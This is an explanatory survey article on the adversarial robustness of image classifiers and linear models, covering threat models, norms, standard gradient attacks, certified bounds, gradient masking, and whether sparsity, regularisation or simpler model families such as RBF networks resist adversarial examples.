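# Adversarial robustness of sparse and simple models, and distillation as a defence

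## What adversarial robustness is and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a trained model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly changes its input to make it fail. A changed input that succeeds is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. For classifiers trained in the ordinary way, researchers have found adversarial examples very close to nearly every picture they have tried. Proposed remedies include making the model sparser or simpler, and distillation, which trains one network on the output probabilities of another. Whether either remedy appears to work depends a good deal on how robustness is measured, and some early measurements overestimated it.

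### A panda, and some older cases

The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a deep network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the pixel values were shifted up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees the same panda. Such changes can still fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed. OpenAI shows a picture of a washer, printed on normal paper and photographed with a smartphone, that a classifier labels a safe.

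Accounts differ on who saw this first. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theory paper, credits Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, starts some years earlier, with attacks on linear spam filters. A more general attack came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013 despite its later posting. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold, on 100 images of handwritten digits. Then they altered a "3" step by step until the classifier took it for a "7", although it looked only faintly like one. (*Wild Patterns* describes these digit attacks as aimed at nonlinear models; the classifier in the experiment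 was linear.)

Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and got AlexNet, a well-known deep network of the time, to label a series of photographs "ostrich". The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

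### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and how much of the input they may change. Without a limit on changes, an attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, and no classifier could withstand that. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) represent the allowed changes around each input as a set $S$. The model is robust at that input if no change in $S$ makes it err.

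The changes an attacker is allowed to make depend on the application. Biggio and colleagues also attacked detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Deleting a keyword is likely to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords, up to a fixed number. Malicious files with five to ten added keywords evaded a linear detector almost every time.

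For images the custom is to let the attacker touch any pixel and to cap the change as a whole with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. Four are in use:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Picture a faint film of noise over the whole image.
- $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Picture a smudge that can be broad and pale or small and dark.
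- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes. Picture a fixed quantity of ink to spend anywhere.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that change, by however much. Picture a few specks of dust.

The choice of norm matters because a model that resists changes that are small in one norm may have no defence against changes that are small in another. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 is a change of size 0.3 in $L_\infty$, 8.4 in $L_2$ and about 235 in $L_1$. Turning one white pixel black is a change of size 1 in every norm. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 therefore allows the shift of all 784 pixels but not the single-pixel change, while an $L_0$ budget of one pixel allows only the single-pixel change.

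The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box and transferred attacks. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model, and these often fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of MNIST and tested examples built against a network trained on one half on a network trained on the other. The examples caused an error rate of 5.9% at their original size and 43% after the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. Random noise of that size caused 2.7%. In the PDF experiments, an attacker with a substitute trained on only 100 files did almost as well as one who knew the detector itself.

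### Two yardsticks, and what a failed attack proves

Robustness can be measured in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a fixed budget. The other measure sets no budget and averages the size of the smallest successful change to each input. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses accuracy at a fixed budget for $L_\infty$ attacks and average distance for $L_2$ attacks. The two measures can disagree because a few inputs that are very hard to attack will raise the average distance, even if a tiny change is enough for most inputs.

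In practice, both numbers usually come from attacks, which can prove that an adversarial example exists but cannot rule one out when they fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a given size will fool it.

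*Wild Patterns* gives an example of the difference. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own PDF malware detector. Against a nonlinear SVM, their most aggressive strategy worked for 0.025% of the malicious files, and they admitted they had no rigorous explanation for this robustness. They later used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable after all.

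The certificate that matters most for sparse and simple models rests on two quantities. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of its input. Let $f_c$ be the score of the class that the model correctly chooses for input $x$, $f_j$ the score of a rival class, and $L_j$ the Lipschitz constant of the difference $f_c - f_j$. A change $\delta$ can shrink the lead over class $j$ by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$. The lead stays positive, and the answer stays the same, as long as

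$$\|\delta\| < \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

A change to the input cannot alter the model's answer if it is smaller than the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. For example, if the margin is 4 and the constant is 2, any change smaller than 2 leaves the answer the same.

The constant depends on the norm used to measure the change. For $L_2$ changes it is the largest $L_2$ norm of the gradient of $f_c - f_j$, and for $L_\infty$ changes it is the largest $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A two-class linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, so the guarantee is exact if one ignores the limits on pixel values. The decision boundary then lies at distance $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_2$ from $x$ in $L_2$ and $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_1$ in $L_\infty$.

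The guarantee also holds for deep networks, but it is often too weak to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each main layer of AlexNet, and the bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11. Multiplying the eight bounds gives about 790,000 for the whole network, not counting the normalisation layers. With a constant that large, a margin of 10 rules out only adversarial changes of up to about a hundred-thousandth. The researchers stressed that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist. A local constant, valid only near one input, gives a larger certified distance but is hard to compute. Weng and colleagues estimate it from sampled gradients and call the resulting score CLEVER, but because the score is an estimate, it does not guarantee robustness.

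### The standard attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient gives the direction of change that increases the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used on the panda, moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in a single step. Each pixel moves in the direction of the gradient's sign, giving $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. No $L_\infty$ attack with the same budget can do better against a two-class linear classifier, but if the function is curved, one large step may miss an adversarial example that lies within the budget.

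Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and moves the input back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an input that changes the model's predicted label. It treats the model as linear around the current input, moves to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

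AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. Because the attacks are fixed, designers cannot make a defence look more robust by tuning them badly. *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2020) cites work by Croce and Hein as evidence that accuracy against the familiar single attacks is an insufficient measure.

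One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows how much the attack matters. Throughout, the $L_\infty$ budget allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
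| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on unaltered images only | 86.0% |

Robust accuracy here is 45.8%. The reported figure would have been ten points higher if the researchers had used only the one-step attack, and the defence would have looked nearly perfect if they had used only examples transferred from the ordinary copy. Even 45.8% is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it. On MNIST, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered their digit network's robust accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. These figures date from 2017 and don't indicate what networks achieve today, but measured robustness still depends on the attack used.

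### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The CIFAR-10 network owes its robustness to adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current model. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method, and the error rate of a digit network on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead and wrote the aim as

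$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. A weak inner attack can spoil the result. When they trained with the one-step method at a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that it produces and showed no robustness to PGD. In their 2020 survey Bai and colleagues describe adversarial training as the method that the field recognises as most effective in practice, though it takes a lot of computing and proves nothing.

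Other defences have seemed robust because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist nearby. The experiments of Biggio and colleagues on malicious PDF files contain an early instance, though they did not use the term. Their neural networks seemed much more robust than their SVMs. The output $g$ of such a network comes from a sigmoid, which flattens near 0 and 1, so its gradient contains the factor $g(1-g)$. At $g = 0.9999$ that factor is about 0.0001, and for many malicious files the attack could not get started. When the researchers added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack could cross the flat region. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on softened probabilities from a first, is the best-known failed defence whose apparent robustness came from gradient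 masking.

One sign of gradient masking is that a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box attack, since an attacker with full knowledge of the model should never do worse. In the CIFAR-10 table, white-box attacks do more damage, as expected. Masking can also distort measurements that don't involve an attack. Bai and colleagues report Ian Goodfellow's objection that masking makes CLEVER overestimate the change needed to fool a model.

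### What "sparse" and "simple" mean

In this literature, "sparse" can refer to at least four properties. Guo and colleagues distinguish sparse connections from sparse activations, and treat sparse inputs as a special case of sparse activations. Work on removing whole neurons adds a fourth.

- Weight sparsity is the share of a model's single weights that are zero. It usually comes from pruning, which sets some weights to zero and then, as a rule, retrains the rest.
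- Structured sparsity removes whole neurons, filters or channels, and leaves a smaller dense network.
- Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that output zero for a given input. It varies from input to input, and networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, have plenty of it without any pruning.
- Sparsity of input features means that the model uses only a few of the features on offer.

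A claim about one of these need not hold for another. A network with 90% of its weights at zero can still respond to every pixel. A linear model that uses only ten pixels is unaffected by changes to the others, but an attacker who can change those ten controls its output completely. Deleting a weight can lower the Lipschitz constant, which strengthens the guarantee, or the margin, which weakens it, or both.

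"Simple" also has several meanings. It can describe a model with few parameters and therefore low capacity, which is the range of functions a model can represent. It can describe a model from a restricted family, such as linear classifiers. Or it can describe a model trained with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small without removing any.

The MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues show that these senses differ in how they relate to robustness. The researchers measured the average distortion needed to make a model fail on every training image. For a linear classifier with a weak penalty on large weights, it was 0.062. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units, which has about 25 times as many weights and belongs to a richer family, needed almost the same distortion, 0.065. Raising the penalty on the linear classifier ten-thousandfold changed neither its family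 nor its number of parameters, yet the distortion rose to 0.14. The classifier's error on ordinary test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

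## Sparse linear classifiers and the attacks they resist

For a two-class linear classifier, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is exactly the size of the smallest change to an input that fools it, so attacks aren't needed to estimate that size. Weight sparsity is the same as input-feature sparsity here, because the classifier ignores any feature whose weight is zero. The formula for the smallest change also explains much of sparsity's effect on robustness, which depends on the norm that limits the attacker.

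### The smallest successful change

Suppose the positive class is correct and the score $w \cdot x + b$ equals the margin $m > 0$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so the attacker needs $w \cdot \delta \le -m$ to reach the decision boundary.

The most that one unit of change can take off the score is the dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta$. This is the classifier's Lipschitz constant for the attacker's norm, and the smallest successful change has size

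$$\|\delta\|_{\min} = \frac{m}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The formula is older than the study of adversarial examples. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm to place a plane between two sets of points with the least total error.

Each attacker's norm has its own dual and its own best attack:

- Against $L_\infty$ attacks the dual is the $L_1$ norm. The attacker shifts every feature by the full budget, against the sign of its weight.
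- Against $L_2$ attacks the dual is the $L_2$ norm again. The attacker shifts each feature in proportion to its weight.
- Against $L_1$ attacks the dual is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute weight. The attacker spends the whole budget on the feature that carries that weight.

### An example with 100 features

Suppose two classifiers each have 100 features, weights with an $L_2$ norm of 1, and a margin of 1 on some input. The dense one has a weight of 0.1 on every feature, and the sparse one has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the other 99. The dense weights have an $L_1$ norm of 10 and an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1, while every $L_p$ norm of the sparse weights is 1.

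| Attacker's norm | Smallest change, dense weights | Smallest change, sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| $L_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $L_1$ | 10 | 1 |

The sparse classifier is ten times harder to fool than the dense one in $L_\infty$, equally hard in $L_2$, and ten times easier in $L_1$. The $L_\infty$ norm limits only the largest change to any feature, so an attacker can change all hundred features at once, and with dense weights the effects add up. The $L_1$ norm limits the total change, so the attacker does best by changing one heavily weighted feature, which the dense classifier doesn't have.

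With $n$ features and a fixed $L_2$ norm, the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms of the weights can each vary by a factor of at most $\sqrt{n}$. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the maximum factor is 28.

The example assumes that both classifiers have the same margin, but deleting weights usually changes the margin. Suppose every feature of the input equals 0.1. The dense classifier still has a score of 1, but the sparse one has a score of only 0.1. The smallest $L_\infty$ change that fools the sparse classifier is then 0.1, the same as for the dense one, and it is ten times easier to fool than the dense one in $L_2$ and a hundred times easier in $L_1$. So sparsity helps against $L_\infty$ attacks only if a few features carry most of the evidence. If the evidence is spread evenly, removing features shrinks the margin by the same factor as the $L_1$ norm of the weights.

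### The lasso as protection against noisy features

The lasso was a standard way to fit sparse linear models well before anyone attacked image classifiers. It is a form of linear regression, so it predicts a number instead of a class. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that this penalty is equivalent to protection against a particular adversary.

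Put the training examples in the rows of a matrix $X$, the features in its columns, and the targets in a vector $y$. The adversary adds a disturbance $\delta_j$ to each column $j$, of $L_2$ length at most $c_j$. The theorem is that

$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta_j\|_2 \le c_j} \|y - (X + \Delta)w\|_2 \;=\; \min_w \Big\{ \|y - Xw\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j| \Big\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_j$. The proof takes two steps. The disturbance subtracts $\sum_j w_j \delta_j$ from the vector of errors, so by the triangle inequality it can lengthen that vector by at most $\sum_j c_j|w_j|$. The adversary achieves exactly this by lining up every column's disturbance with the existing error.

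The result depends on three conditions. The loss must be the length of the error vector, not its square, although the ordinary lasso has the same solutions for a suitably adjusted $\lambda$. The features must be on a common scale, with the same bound $c$ for each. The adversary must have a separate limit for each feature, with no joint limit across features. If the bound applies instead to the total disturbance of the matrix, the penalty becomes the $L_2$ norm of the weights, which doesn't produce sparse solutions.

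Xu and colleagues also used the adversary to explain why the lasso drops features. A feature gets zero weight if some allowed disturbance would make it irrelevant, for instance if its column is nearly at right angles to the target and to all the useful features. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) interprets this as relying only on the most stable features. This is a little loose, since in the ordinary lasso every feature faces a disturbance of the same size. The lasso keeps the features that are useful enough to stay relevant under every allowed disturbance.

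The theorem's adversary corrupts the training data and may concentrate all the change allowed to a feature in one example. An attacker who alters inputs after training faces a different limit, which applies to each input separately and covers all its features together. The theorem therefore does not show that lasso models resist adversarial examples in general.

Xu and colleagues proved that the lasso is also fragile in another sense, because deleting a single training example can change its predictions drastically. In their construction, every feature appears twice, and the two copies match in all training examples but one. That example has a target of zero, zeros in the first copies and other values in the second copies. When it is included, a solution that uses only the first copies is optimal. When it is deleted, a solution that uses only the second copies is just as good, and its error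 on the deleted example can be as large as any error the lasso can make on such data. For regression with an $L_2$ penalty, the effect of deleting one example shrinks in proportion to the number of examples.

### Adversarial training for linear regression

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied the adversary who matters for adversarial examples, one who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$. In linear regression the dual norm gives the worst case directly, with no need for an attack such as PGD:

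$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \big(y_i - (x_i + \delta_i)\cdot w\big)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|y_i - x_i \cdot w| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Training against $L_\infty$ attacks therefore penalises the $L_1$ norm of the weights and, like the lasso, gives sparse solutions. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted how the weights changed as they varied the strength of the lasso and of $L_\infty$ adversarial training. The two plots were almost indistinguishable.

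They proved an exact match under three conditions: the targets are positive, each feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that $\|w\|_* \le \min_i |y_i|/\|x_i\|$. The last condition keeps every prediction at or below its target, so all the errors have the same sign. Because the features average zero, the sum of the errors doesn't depend on the weights. The objective then reduces to the ordinary squared error plus a term that grows with $\|w\|_*$. This is equivalent to the lasso for $L_\infty$ attacks and to ridge regression (squared error plus a penalty on the squared $L_2$ norm) for $L_2$ attacks. No formula converts $\varepsilon$ into the matching $\lambda$. Outside these conditions, the match is approximate and requires features distributed symmetrically around zero.

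The two methods differ more clearly when there are more features than examples. Many choices of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Whenever $\varepsilon$ is below a certain threshold, $L_\infty$ adversarial training finds the perfect fit with the smallest $L_1$ norm. The lasso only approaches that solution as $\lambda$ goes to zero. On synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly at the threshold they had calculated. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, adversarial training sets every weight to zero.

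Robustness still depends on whether the penalty matches the attack. The perfect fit with the smallest $L_2$ norm can be fragile under $L_\infty$ attacks, and Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features. In their experiments, adding features made the model more robust when the norms matched.

For classification, the worst-case loss on an example is the ordinary loss after subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ from the margin. This encourages sparsity less strongly than a lasso penalty does, because the subtraction barely increases the loss on an example with a large margin, whereas a lasso penalty penalises large weights however well the classifier is doing.

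Adversarial training also has a practical advantage over the lasso, because a good choice of $\varepsilon$, unlike a good choice of $\lambda$, doesn't depend on how noisy the targets are. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes, an $\varepsilon$ set without any tuning did about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation. They had to use a general-purpose solver, but *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) has since provided dedicated solvers for data with many features. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses adversarial regression as a step in a method for finding sparse summaries of data.

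### Pruning a linear digit classifier

Pruning is another way to get sparse weights, and Guo and colleagues tested its effect on linear classifiers before studying deep networks.

They began with a theorem about averages over a data set. Assume that two classes are equally common and that the classifier has the same accuracy $t$ on both. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. Write $r_2$ for the average $L_2$ distance to the decision boundary, counting misclassified inputs as zero, and $r_\infty$ for the robust accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$. Then

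$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

If we treat the two averages as fixed, $r_2$ is largest when $w$ points along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. For images that means dense weights, since the average "1" and the average "7" differ in many pixels. The bound on $r_\infty$ is largest when all the weight is on the one pixel where the averages differ most. Guo and colleagues proved similar formulas for more than two classes, but with extra assumptions, and in that case the $L_2$ result, like the $L_\infty$ one, is only an upper bound.

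They concluded from the second formula that very sparse weights imply relatively robust classification in $L_\infty$. The theorem doesn't establish that, because an upper bound on robust accuracy can be high while robust accuracy is low. The exact distance $m/\|w\|_1$ is a better reason to expect the effect, although making the weights sparse can also reduce the margin $m$.

Guo and colleagues trained ten linear classifiers on MNIST to tell "1" from "7", and ten more to recognise all ten digits. Accuracy on unaltered test digits was 99.17% for the first group and 92.26% for the second. The researchers then repeatedly set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained the rest. After 16 rounds of this pruning, 99.74% of the weights were zero, so a classifier for "1" and "7" used about two of the 784 pixels.

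Against $L_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose as the weights became sparser, until the classifiers began to fail on unaltered digits. This measurement is fairly reliable for two classes, because the fast gradient sign method is then the best possible attack. The $L_2$ distance did not rise, and for "1" against "7" it fell slightly after the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001 as measured with DeepFool and from 2.315 to 2.306 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method that uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful change. A drop of less than half a percent is too small to matter in practice, but it was several times the spread between the ten classifiers and came well before accuracy on unaltered digits started to fall.

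The results fit the dual-norm formula for both attackers. The deep networks in the same study became more robust to $L_2$ attacks as well. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) also report protection against $L_\infty$ attacks in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, but they made the input sparse instead of the weights. Neither study tested $L_1$ attacks, where the formula predicts that sparse weights do worst.

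### Spam, malware and attackers who change few features

Sparse weights are least secure in the applications where linear classifiers have faced real adversaries, such as spam filtering. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, because a heavily rewritten message no longer works as an advertisement. If the filter relies on a handful of words, the spammer need only change those. But sparse weights are attractive on phones and embedded devices because they save memory and computing time and make decisions easier to interpret. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*.

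Earlier researchers had relied on intuition when they recommended even weights. Demontis and colleagues derived the recommendation from a theorem about support vector machines. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) had proved the theorem in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, alongside their work on the lasso. An SVM minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for a training example on the correct side with a score of at least 1 and rises linearly as the score falls below 1. Suppose an adversary can disturb the training examples by a total of at most $c$. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss is then equivalent to minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus $c\|w\|_*$. The theorem requires data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. Some example is then always on the wrong side, and the adversary can apply the entire disturbance to it, adding $\|w\|_*$ to the loss per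 unit.

Demontis and colleagues modelled the attacker who changes few features with the $L_1$ norm, for which the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight. This penalty pushes the weights towards a common small size, so no single word is worth much to a spammer, but almost none of the weights are zero. As a compromise they proposed what they call an octagonal regulariser,

$$(1-\rho)\|w\|_1 + \rho\|w\|_\infty, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

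The first term favours zero weights, and the second keeps the remaining weights even. Raising $\rho$ makes the weights less sparse but the classifier more secure. They measured evenness as $E = \|w\|_1 / (d\,\|w\|_\infty)$, where $d$ is the number of features. In the example with 100 features, the dense weights have $E = 1$ and the single weight has $E = 0.01$.

An $L_1$ budget only roughly limits the number of features an attack can change. The best $L_1$ attack on a linear classifier concentrates on few features, but attacks on deep networks can succeed without doing so. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, let each pixel value move by at most 32 steps out of 255, and the $L_1$ attacks kept a median of 97% of their success against ordinarily trained networks.

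For spam, Demontis and colleagues used emails from a 2007 collection and recorded whether each of 200 words was present. For malware, they used PDF files described by counts of 114 keywords. As in the earlier PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker could add keywords but not delete them. They compared five SVMs that differed in their penalty, training on 500 examples at a time and attacking with full knowledge of the classifier. The SVM with the $L_\infty$ penalty lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal SVM was somewhat less secure but had much sparser weights.

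The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because the researchers chose each classifier's settings to maximise a mixture of accuracy, evenness and sparsity. Evenness was also an unreliable predictor of security. On the PDF files, the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard SVM although its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the ban on deleting keywords, which the evenness measure $E$ does not take into account. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot exploit a large weight on a keyword that marks a file as malicious.

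As an illustration, Demontis and colleagues also disguised a handwritten "9" as an "8". With an $L_1$ budget worth about eight pixels turned from black to white, the $L_\infty$-penalty and octagonal SVMs were more robust. Under an $L_2$ attack, the standard SVM and an SVM with an elastic-net penalty, which mixes the $L_1$ norm with the squared $L_2$ norm, were more robust. Where $L_2$ attacks are more likely, they suggest keeping the standard SVM, or accepting some loss of security with the elastic net if the weights have to be sparse.

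## Simpler model families compared with deep networks

Besides making weights sparse, researchers have looked for robustness in model families that are simpler than deep networks: radial basis function networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and, more recently, classifiers trained with an entropy term. There is a plausible reason to expect most of them to be robust, but comparing them with deep networks is difficult because a model can become harder to fool just by responding less to its input.

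### A classifier that never changes its answer

A classifier that labels every picture "3" is infinitely far from a different answer, because no change to a picture can alter its output, but it gets only about a tenth of MNIST digits right. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, point out that only a constant classifier can guarantee a minimum distance to a different answer at every possible input. They therefore measure "astuteness", the share of inputs at which a classifier is both right and stable. Robust accuracy is a similar measure that relies on attacks to judge stability.

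A classifier that always predicts the same class has a robust accuracy of about 10% on MNIST at any perturbation budget, so its low score shows that it is useless. Robust accuracy doesn't reveal this when one class is much more common than the other. DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, has around 120,000 legitimate apps and 5,000 malicious ones, so a detector that calls every app legitimate has 96% accuracy and 96% robust accuracy but detects no malicious apps. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) instead count how many malicious apps evade detection when the detector flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones. By this measure, a detector that flags nothing misses every malicious app, and one that flags everything exceeds the limit on false alarms.

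### Strong and weak regularisation

The same study contains one of the fairer tests of simplicity, because it compares two versions of the same model with similar accuracy on clean data. Demontis and colleagues trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of five kinds of classifier to tell "8" from "9" in MNIST: linear SVMs, SVMs with a radial basis kernel, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Under white-box $L_2$ attacks, the strongly regularised version of each classifier made fewer errors, and each difference was statistically significant over ten runs.

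The explanation is that the dual-norm result for linear classifiers holds approximately for other models too. An attacker with a small budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*.$$

Strong regularisation makes a model's function smoother and its input gradients smaller, so a perturbation of the same size changes the output less. Increasing the weight penalty on the neural network reduced both the size of its gradients and its error under attack.

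Gradient size can't rank different kinds of model by vulnerability. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Part of the reason is that gradient size depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing a linear classifier's weights and bias by ten makes the gradient of its score ten times smaller without moving the decision boundary. Vulnerability depends on the gradient relative to the margin. Nonlinear models in this experiment also tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones, which is evidence against the idea that the simplest family is the safest.

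On DREBIN, where the attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 features to an app, the strongly regularised versions were again more robust. But a heavy enough penalty also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did for Szegedy and colleagues' linear digit classifier, so neither experiment shows that more regularisation is always better.

Simplicity also helps the attacker. Demontis and colleagues built adversarial examples on one model, the substitute, and tried them on another. On average, the examples transferred better when the substitute was strongly regularised. A weakly regularised model has a bumpier loss that depends more on its training set, so an attack often stops at a nearby error that other models don't share. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked almost as well as those trained on all of it.

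### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network judges an input by its distance from stored centres. In the shallow version that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014, the probability of a class has the form

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\!\big(-(x-\mu)^\top B\,(x-\mu)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the centre and the matrix $B$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. A linear score keeps growing for as long as the input moves along the weights. The RBF score is high only near the centre, so pushing an input into unfamiliar territory should lower the network's confidence.

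That is what happened on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25:

| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (a deep network) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network's confidence averaged 60.6% on unaltered digits, so a user could have spotted most attacked digits by the drop in confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in this limited sense. They also fed the models 10,000 images of pure noise and counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images, the softmax classifier on 59.8% and the RBF network on none.

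The RBF network still gave the wrong label for more than half of the attacked digits. Goodfellow and colleagues don't report its error on unaltered digits, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the attack caused. They say that RBF units generalise poorly because they don't tolerate ordinary variation, such as a digit drawn slightly to one side. When they tried deeper networks with similar units, every model that resisted the attack had a high error on its own training data. The attack was also a single step designed only to make the right label less likely. An attacker who wants a confident mistake would move the digit towards the centre of another class, and the experiment gives little indication of how far the digit would have to move.

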